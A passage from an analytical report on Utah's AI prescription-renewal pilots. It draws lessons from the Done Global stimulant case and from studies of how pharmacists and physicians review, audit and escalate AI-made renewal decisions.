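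The feature closest to AI renewal was "auto-refill". After the first diagnosis, the software generated a message stating that the patient wanted a refill, and a prescriber signed the prescription on that basis. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers authorised refills for patients in hospital on involuntary psychiatric holds, and for others who had died.

Brody alone prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 patients, about 60 each, without evaluating any of the patients or reading any of their records. He said a refill took him 30 seconds, which works out to about 55 hours for one refill per patient.

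A working automated screen could have protected Done's patients better than a human signature did. The identity check and interview in Doctronic's automated screen would have stopped a refill for someone who had died, and might have revealed some of the psychiatric crises.

### What the pharmacies noticed and did

A pharmacist looking at a single Adderall prescription could not tell that the first appointment had been too short or that nobody had opened the record. According to the indictment, pharmacies ordinarily relied on information from the prescriber, and Done gave them false patient records and false statements about its practices.

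They had much better evidence about the company as a whole, because they saw many of its prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Walmart, CVS and others blocking ADHD drug prescriptions from online startups* reported that pharmacies across the country were worried about how many stimulants clinicians at Done and a similar company, Cerebral, were prescribing. Walmart blocked some of Done's clinicians, so its pharmacists could not fill their prescriptions. Individual branches of CVS and Walgreens did the same. CVS also interviewed at least two Done clinicians.

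In May 2022, Walmart and CVS announced that they would stop filling controlled-substance prescriptions from Cerebral and Done. Reuters' *Walmart, CVS to halt filling prescriptions for controlled substances by Cerebral, Done* (2022) reported that Walmart made its decision after an audit and that CVS had been unable to resolve its concerns. Rite Aid adopted the same policy across its 2,350 pharmacies, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Rite Aid denies some prescriptions from telehealth startups* reported, while Walgreens continued to judge prescriptions individually.

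These refusals were a real check and came before the criminal charges, but they were late. According to the indictment, the conspiracy began in about February 2020, more than two years before the chains' announcements. Done's operation distributed over 37 million pills in all. If a typical prescription was for 60 pills, pharmacists filled more than 600,000 prescriptions.

Done first responded to pharmacies' refusals by claiming to have strong compliance measures. Its founder then created a second business, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get past the pharmacies' blocks. A pharmacy that blocks a prescriber by name has to identify and block it again when the orders arrive under another name.

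Refusals of single prescriptions had even less effect. Jonathan Decker, a Done physician, prescribed methamphetamine, a legal but tightly controlled medicine, to a patient with an active substance-use disorder. The patient later told him that several pharmacies had refused to fill it, according to STL.News' *Dr. Jonathan Decker Convicted in 2 Million Stimulant Pill Scheme* (2026). Those pharmacists had done their job, but the patient could keep looking for one who would fill the prescription. Their refusals would have achieved more if reports of them had reached someone with the authority and will to stop Decker.

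### How the criminal case ended

In November 2025, a federal jury convicted Done founder Ruthia He and Brody of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, distributing them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026, a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. The fraud cost insurers about $12.3 million, partly through false claims that Done used urine drug tests and that patients had already tried other medicines.

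National Law Review noted that prosecutors in the Done Global case at first charged only two executives, who were accused of causing doctors and pharmacies to break the rules, and not the doctors who wrote the prescriptions or the pharmacies that filled them. Prosecutors later pursued clinicians too. By early October 2026, a jury had convicted Decker on seven of 11 counts, making him the 11th person convicted in the wider case.

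Decker plans to appeal. His lawyer argues that flaws in a doctor's prescribing process do not prove drug trafficking, and objects that the judge excluded testimony from patients who felt Decker had helped them. The appeal could test when poor medical practice becomes a crime, which would also matter to a physician whose name is on thousands of automated renewals.

A grand jury indicted the company itself in December 2025, together with Mindful Mental Wellness, according to the Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*. Bloomberg Government's *Telehealth Firm Indicted on Alleged $100 Million Adderall Scheme* reported that settlement talks had failed both before and after the executives' trial. Legal Reader's *Michigan Doctor Convicted in Stimulant Distribution Case* reported that the charges against the company were still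 pending after Decker's conviction.

### The pharmacist's corresponding responsibility

Pharmacies had a strong legal reason to act against Done. Federal rules require that a prescription for a controlled substance have a legitimate medical purpose and that an individual practitioner issue it in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for meeting these requirements, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription".

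Under this duty, according to the indictment, a pharmacist must judge whether a prescription is legitimate before dispensing it and is not legally obliged to fill a doubtful one. A pharmacist who deliberately ignores a high probability that a prescription has no legitimate purpose can be prosecuted alongside the prescriber. The Drug Enforcement Administration can also revoke a pharmacy's registration, which would stop it from selling controlled drugs.

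Utah's renewal pilots exclude controlled substances, so this duty does not apply to their prescriptions. Pharmacists must still carry out the drug use review described at the start, and can face discipline or a lawsuit if they are careless. But they do not risk a drug-trafficking charge for filling a levothyroxine renewal that needed a blood test first. A pharmacy chain therefore has less reason to audit the company that sent the prescription.

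The warning signs also differ. Stimulants have a street value, and many patients at Done were seeking them. A sudden rise in Adderall prescriptions from a few clinicians is easy to notice, and states run monitoring databases that let pharmacists see a patient's controlled drugs from other pharmacies. Unsafe renewals of a blood-pressure drug would probably be scattered among thousands of suitable ones with the same drug, dose and quantity, so pharmacists could not tell from the orders which patients had a dangerous potassium level.

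Some of the lesson still applies. Because Utah requires a label on AI renewals, a pharmacy chain could count them, compare them with ordinary renewals, and look for unusual rates of early fills or interaction alerts. It could then report a common fault to the state instead of leaving each pharmacist to handle one case at a time. The Done case also suggests that the state should receive reports of pharmacists' refusals directly. If only the company receives them, the problem may be reported only to whoever caused it, as when Decker's patient told only Decker about the refusals.

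Extending AI renewal to controlled drugs would raise a harder problem, because the federal rule requires an "individual practitioner" and software probably does not qualify as one. A pharmacist who knew that an AI had made the decision might have reason to question whether the order was a prescription at all. The law firm Quarles' newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* lists AI's effect on corresponding responsibility as an unsettled question. It also describes the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe approved drugs where state law allows it.

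According to Quarles, it is also unclear whether a pharmacy in another state may fill an AI renewal from Utah for an ordinary medicine, because most state laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription. Doctronic asks patients to choose a pharmacy in Utah, according to Healthesystems' *What Utah’s AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Signals* (2026). But a patient who moves or travels may ask to transfer the prescription to another state, and the pharmacist there would have to decide whether it was valid.

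### Proposals for a stronger role

Some pharmacists want a human clinician to stay involved in each decision. Silvia Sacalis is a pharmacist and vice president at Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits. In the company's discussion of the pilot, she argued that clinicians must remain central to reviewing and validating care. She said that under the planned phases, some patients could receive renewals for up to a year without direct human review. Good average results would not reassure her if the service overlooked a few patients. Mohamed Jalloh, the pharmacist who opposes AI renewals of psychiatric medicines, goes further and considers it imprudent for an AI to authorise renewals at all.

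Requiring a pharmacist's approval would address Sacalis's concern about patients whom nobody reviews. It would not necessarily address her other concern, that patients may report their symptoms badly because of poor health literacy or cognitive impairment. The pharmacist would have to speak to the patient or see a record to correct those reports.

In an editorial, Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose stricter review when the possible harm is more severe, harder to reverse or harder to monitor. Lower-risk functions include summarising a medication history, spotting possible duplicates and identifying missing tests. A pharmacist and a prescriber would both have to approve starting a treatment, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic, or substituting or stopping a drug. They ask for special care with blood thinners, insulin, opioids, chemotherapy and several other types of treatment.

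The framework's list of high-risk actions omits renewals because a renewal neither starts nor changes a treatment. Yet for the 81-year-old on apixaban described earlier, the danger was leaving the dose unchanged. A state that adopted the framework would have to classify renewals by drug and patient as well as by type of action. The editorial concludes more generally that AI prescribing should stay under pharmacists' governance and never be autonomous in high-risk cases, which suggests that an apixaban renewal would belong in the strict category.

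Two of the editorial's other proposals would help with any renewal. The system would have to list the data it used and any missing fact that could change the decision, such as kidney function or pregnancy. If a critical fact was missing, it would request more information instead of recommending treatment. The pharmacists who oversee the system would also see its performance data and incident reports, and could restrict or halt a function. A Utah pharmacist can escalate a renewal but cannot suspend the pilot.

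The editorial acknowledges that its proposed framework has not been tested in a trial. It calls for evaluations that measure intercepted errors, pharmacists' workload, treatment delays and harm to patients. Doctronic's contract adds the rate of pharmacist escalation as a measure only in Phase Two, so the pilot's first phase was not designed to provide this kind of evaluation.

### Letting pharmacists renew the medicines themselves

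Nau and others think it would be simpler to let pharmacists renew prescriptions. Nau told Drug Topics that if a state trusts software to renew a medicine with limited information, pharmacists should have at least as much authority. They know which medicines they have dispensed to the patient and can assess whether treatment should continue. Utah has been writing new rules on pharmacist prescribing, so such a change is plausible there.

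Sandy Shtab, who follows state policy for Healthesystems, says the pilot bypasses pharmacists, who are qualified and already available. She notes that pharmacists have sought authority for years to do similar work under agreements with doctors, but their efforts to change the law have failed. She asks whether states are letting AI make decisions that they still don't let other qualified professionals make.

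A state that considers the dispensing record and a patient's answers sufficient for software to renew a prescription can hardly call them insufficient for a pharmacist who has the same answers and a blood-pressure cuff. But if that information is not enough for a safe renewal, a pharmacist's authority does not make up for the gap. Nau's claim that pharmacists know all the medicines a patient receives also holds only if the patient uses one pharmacy or the pharmacist can see prescriptions filled elsewhere.

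Pharmacist renewal would also remove a layer of protection. When a doctor prescribes and a pharmacist dispenses, each can catch the other's mistakes. A pharmacist who does both works without that check and earns money from the sale that follows a renewal. A service could separate the two roles by having one pharmacist review the AI's interview and authorise the renewal, while a pharmacist at another company dispenses the medicine.

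### Objections on cost and delay

The cheapness of AI renewals depends on their needing little human work. Suppose that a careful pharmacist review takes five minutes and that the pharmacist's time costs $70 an hour. Each review then costs

$70 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ $5.80

which is more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. A service with 100,000 renewals a year would need about 8,300 hours of review, the work of four or five full-time pharmacists. Either patients would pay more, or the company would press for faster reviews. Done's 30-second signatures are an extreme example of where that pressure can lead.

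Reviewing only the riskier renewals would reduce the cost. If one renewal in ten involved a drug such as apixaban or sacubitril-valsartan, or a patient with a warning sign, the same service would need about 830 hours, or $0.58 for each renewal it issued. The saving depends on the service identifying the riskier renewals correctly, and a patient with an unreported illness and an ordinary prescription would go unreviewed.

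Pharmacist review can also delay treatment. If the reviewing pharmacist works only on weekdays, a request on Friday evening waits until Monday, and a patient with one tablet left may miss doses. This is a fair objection to a single approval queue with office hours, but a weaker one where the pharmacist can give a short emergency supply while someone looks for the missing information. For a patient on a blood thinner with an overdue kidney test, a few days' supply avoids an abrupt interruption without another 90 days at a dose that may be wrong.

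Utah could test a stronger pharmacist role before requiring it everywhere. It could randomly assign some AI renewals to a pharmacist who receives the interview and any available test results, leave the rest under the present arrangement, and compare the problems found, the minutes spent and the days of medicine patients missed. It could also measure how many problems dispensing pharmacists overlook by sending test orders with known faults to pharmacies that had agreed to take part, and canceling each one before anyone received the medicine.

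## Physician review and escalation: what studies of doctors checking AI found

Doctors in Utah's pilots do three jobs. They review prescriptions before issuance, which can stop an unsuitable one from reaching the patient. They also review prescriptions after issuance, when they can only limit the harm, for instance by calling the patient or having the software corrected. Finally, they take over escalated cases and can question the patient, order a test or change the treatment, but only for patients whose cases are escalated.

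### How carefully doctors renew prescriptions now

For *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, a researcher watched five doctors at a Finnish health centre renew prescriptions, observing each doctor for 31 to 73 minutes. Seven of their colleagues then discussed the findings in two groups. The doctors regarded a renewal as a decision about treatment, but said it became a technical task when they had many requests and little time. They saw little need to monitor drugs they considered harmless, such as melatonin, antihistamines and paracetamol.

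The Finnish doctors had to search several databases that did not update one another, and could seldom find out everything a patient was taking. Patients could not add information to a renewal request, so a doctor with a question had to contact them. An AI that interviews every patient has an advantage in gathering this information. But the doctors could look up laboratory results, and often knew the patient, because the centre assigns each resident a personal doctor. Renewals may be less careful at clinics without that arrangement, or when researchers are not observing.

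The Finnish study did not measure mistakes, but *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* gives figures for one type of decision, overriding a software warning that a drug could harm the patient's kidneys. When physicians overrode these warnings on renewals, the override was appropriate in only 55 of 150 cases (37%). The error rate across all renewals would be much lower, because this sample includes only those where a physician dismissed a warning.

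Salema, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)*, put the rate of prescribing errors in English general practice at about 5% of prescriptions. *Outcomes of Structured Medication Reviews for Selected Patients* cites a government review that judged 10% of English primary care prescriptions inappropriate, often because another treatment would have suited the patient better. The two figures measure different things, and both include new prescriptions, but either one suggests that an AI could make some errors and still match doctors.

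Lack of time explains much of this. *Negotiating the polypharmacy paradox* describes three general practices where receptionists would not issue a repeat prescription if the patient's medication review was overdue. A doctor or pharmacist then either invited the patient to a review or read the notes and moved the review date forward. Of the 18 reviews the researchers filmed, only three took less than 10 minutes, and seven took more than 20.

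Few doctors could spend 10 minutes on every refill request. According to the AMA's *Why academic physicians are still “tethered” to the EHR*, these requests rose by 2.3, or 19.3%, for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. That implies a total of about 14, which would take more than two hours at 10 minutes each. A doctor quoted in *General Practitioners and Pharmacists’ Perspectives on Electronic Prescribing for Multidose Drug Dispensing* also complained of receiving a separate request for each prescription, even for a patient with 20 medicines.

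### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias can affect even well-prepared doctors. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a randomised trial of this effect. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

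Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, assessing the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

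Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, physicians in the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A doctor who approves AI renewals sees the AI's decision unless the service hides it.

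The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with no advice. It also tested diagnosis rather than renewals, and half of the advice in the second group was wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer in Utah would see. It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the effect of flawed advice on such a reviewer. Frequent errors give a reviewer more chances to be misled but also more reason to become suspicious, while a long run of sensible recommendations may encourage trust.

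*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Choosing senior doctors as reviewers would therefore reduce automation bias but not remove it.

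Checking an AI's draft is closer to approving a renewal. The PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 US primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unchanged. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

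If doctors missed around 70% of unsuitable requests, their review before a prescription is issued would be a much weaker check. In the invented telehealth service described at the start, doctors were assumed to miss 30%, and about 16 of 300 unsuitable requests got past all three checks when the misses were independent. With a 70% miss rate, about 37 would get past.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in about three-quarters of cases, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

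*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also gives some reassurance. In this randomised trial, a chatbot interviewed patients and prepared their cases for specialists. The specialists' notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans from those of colleagues who had no chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the specialists did not simply copy the AI. However, the comparison pooled all the cases, so it could easily miss a problem confined to the few in which the chatbot was wrong.

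### Changing what the reviewer sees

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each case. This score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

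Physicians with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, although the true benefit could be small. Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial did not replicate the original 14-point loss or measure how much of it remained.

A traffic light could help someone reviewing a prescription renewal see that the AI had misread a patient's answer. It would be less useful if it and the AI both overlooked the same problem, such as a missing kidney result, and a wrong green light might then make the reviewer less careful.

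Citations carry a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were less sure of their first answer may have been readier to see support for the AI's. Still, a clinical guideline cited beside a recommendation to renew a prescription could persuade a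 doctor to approve a renewal that the guideline does not justify for that patient.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

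Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. A renewal service could record the doctor's independent decision and send any disagreement with the AI to a second doctor, instead of asking the first to reconsider. This would cost more, but it would prevent the first doctor from dropping a correct objection because of the AI's recommendation.

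### When the AI takes the history and a doctor signs off

Google has tested a system in which the AI interviews the patient and a doctor makes the decision later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, used a restricted version of AMIE, the company's medical chatbot. It could ask questions but was not supposed to give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checked each reply for such advice and rewrote the reply if necessary. After the interview, the system wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

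A supervising doctor then read the transcript, the note and the draft message. The doctor could edit the note and the message, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The patient received no medical advice until the doctor approved it. Similarly, a Utah patient in Phase One gets no renewal without a doctor's approval.

The researchers tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of 20 early-career primary care doctors and one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, also handled each scenario under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors did not know whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Independent doctors rated most of the results, and software graded the leading diagnosis.

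| Measure | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important warning symptoms covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after the doctor's review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

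AMIE did best on most measures, but the comparison probably underestimates how well clinicians can do. They had no training in this way of working, which is unusual because doctors normally discuss a diagnosis during the interview. The interviews were also text chats, which suit a chatbot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Supervising AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A renewal service is unlikely to save as much, because many renewals now get only a brief look, and reading a long AI interview could take a doctor longer than that. In Google's study, AMIE's notes were wordier than those of the human groups and took slightly longer to review.

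The doctors' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's work. They improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. In 43% of scenarios, the independent raters thought the supervising doctor had not edited the patient message appropriately. However, the doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations.

This may be because the supervising doctors had no training in the task and, as they told interviewers, too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. They may also have disagreed with the raters about what makes a good note. Still, the results are a reason to measure what a doctor's approval adds. A renewal service could give its doctors test cases, some with known faults, and count how many faults they catch and how many sound renewals they wrongly hold back.

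### What an audit of a sample can find

In Doctronic's third phase, doctors will review only 5–10% of renewals. By the method used earlier, if ten harmful renewals occur in a month, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. But the doctor also has to recognise the problem. If doctors review a random share *s* of all renewals and recognise a share *r* of the harmful ones they see, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is

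1 − (1 − s × r)^10

| Share of harmful renewals that doctors recognise | Chance of finding at least one, 5% sample | Chance of finding at least one, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 30% | 52% |
| 30%, roughly as in the study of message drafts | 14% | 26% |
| None, because the decisive facts are missing | 0% | 0% |

Doctors who find one harmful renewal by checking a sample will still miss most of the others. If there were 120 harmful renewals in a year, doctors would read about six of them in a 5% sample and about 12 in a 10% sample.

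If a doctor reviews a case 15 days into a 90-day supply, a phone call can't undo the doses already taken but could still prevent the other 75 days of use. A monthly audit would often happen after day 15.

An audit can protect patients outside the sample if the company searches for similar cases. Suppose a doctor finds that the AI renewed apixaban for a patient who had mentioned taking ibuprofen. Doctronic has to log every decision point, so it could find every other patient with the same combination and call them. It could not search for dangerous potassium levels this way, because its logs would not contain them.

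Doctors can also find more harmful renewals by choosing higher-risk cases to review. Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals a month, 100 of them for higher-risk drugs, and those 100 include six of the ten harmful renewals. A random sample of 50 from the whole service would have about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful renewal. Taking all 50 from the higher-risk group would raise the chance to about 99%, but doctors would never see the four harmful renewals for ordinary drugs. Taking 25 from each group would give about an 85% chance and still allow some check on the ordinary drugs.

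This matters more if the formulary grows. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add medicines once the system has proved safe, and mentioned diabetes drugs and GLP-1s (used for diabetes and weight loss). If a new drug accounted for 20 of 1,000 monthly renewals, a random 5% sample would include about one of them. For each new drug, the company could go back to reviewing every prescription before it is issued. Utah's amended contract already requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group before the group can advance.

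### What happens after the AI asks for a doctor

An escalation works only if the patient reaches a doctor who has the relevant facts and makes a sound decision in time. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows telehealth patients from an AI's escalation to the doctor's final decision. Utah's published results include doctors' opinions on whether the escalations were appropriate, but not what happened to the patients.

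The closest evidence is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 patients chatted with the AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Three times, the physician clarified something with the patient, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. The practice sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

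Ninety-eight of the 100 patients completed the appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered and one was outside Massachusetts at the time of her telehealth visit, so the practice had to cancel it under state law. A telehealth service that operates under one state's rules could lose travelling patients in the same way.

These patients already had an appointment when they spoke to the AI, and they received $25 to $50 for taking part. Their high attendance is therefore only weak evidence that patients who expect an instant renewal would attend after learning that they must see a doctor first.

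The study gives better evidence on whether doctors receive the case. In 16 of 60 surveys (27%), the clinician reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for only 61% of visits, so the true share could be higher or lower. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the practice sent the transcript to the trainee but not to the senior doctor who oversaw the treatment plan.

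A doctor who has not read the case can ask the patient again, but may not know why the AI escalated it. For a renewal, a useful handover would start with that reason, then give the patient's answers, the dispensing record, any missing test results and the number of tablets left. The doctor can use the tablet count to judge how urgent the decision is. Two apixaban tablets, for example, would last one day.

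Waiting times vary widely between services. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner is assigned to every conversation, must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit them or take over. Legion's agreement reportedly allows 24 business hours for an urgent case to reach a clinician's queue. In Finland, an electronic renewal request lapses if the health centre doesn't process it within eight days. Mo's approach is the safest for a patient with urgent symptoms, but the service can handle fewer patients because a doctor must follow every conversation throughout.

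K Health, another telehealth company that Vedadi and colleagues describe, has no separate escalation step. Its chatbot interviews the patient first, then a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient in every case. Patients don't have to decide whether to ask for a doctor, and a clinician reviews every prescription before the company issues it. However, clinicians also have to spend time on easy renewals.

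Price can also discourage patients from completing the handover, and Doctronic's agreement does not set the cost of an escalated request. Some patients would rather give up than pay or wait, and they might return to their usual doctor, try another website with different answers, or go without the medicine.

Consider an invented group of 100 escalated patients who all need a doctor's decision. Eighty of them accept the wait and the price. The doctor has read the case for 73% of these, in line with the Boston surveys, and decides correctly for 90% of them. Without having read it, the doctor decides correctly for 60%. The number of patients who get a correct decision is

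80 × (0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.60) ≈ 66

If doctors read every case, the number of patients who get a correct decision would rise to 72. If all 100 patients reached a doctor, it would rise to 82. In this example, a free and prompt appointment would help more than better paperwork, but better paperwork would help more in a service with few dropouts and poor summaries. Under the method used to calculate a catch rate of about 75% from Utah's early results, all 100 patients would count as caught, including the 34 who never got a correct decision.

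The doctor's employer can also affect the outcome. A company that earns money from completed renewals has a reason to prefer doctors who approve quickly. Doctronic's own physicians review its AI's decisions and take over escalated cases. Nothing suggests that the company has pressured them, but Done Global showed how much a payment scheme can distort prescribing.

A company can reduce this conflict by paying doctors the same amount whether they refuse or approve, and by paying them for time spent finding a missing result. Regulators could also give a random sample of escalated cases to doctors outside the company, without showing them the first doctor's decision. If the outside doctors refused many more renewals, the company's doctors might be too lenient, or they might have learned something from the patient that wasn't in the case file. Calling the patient could help determine which explanation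 is right.
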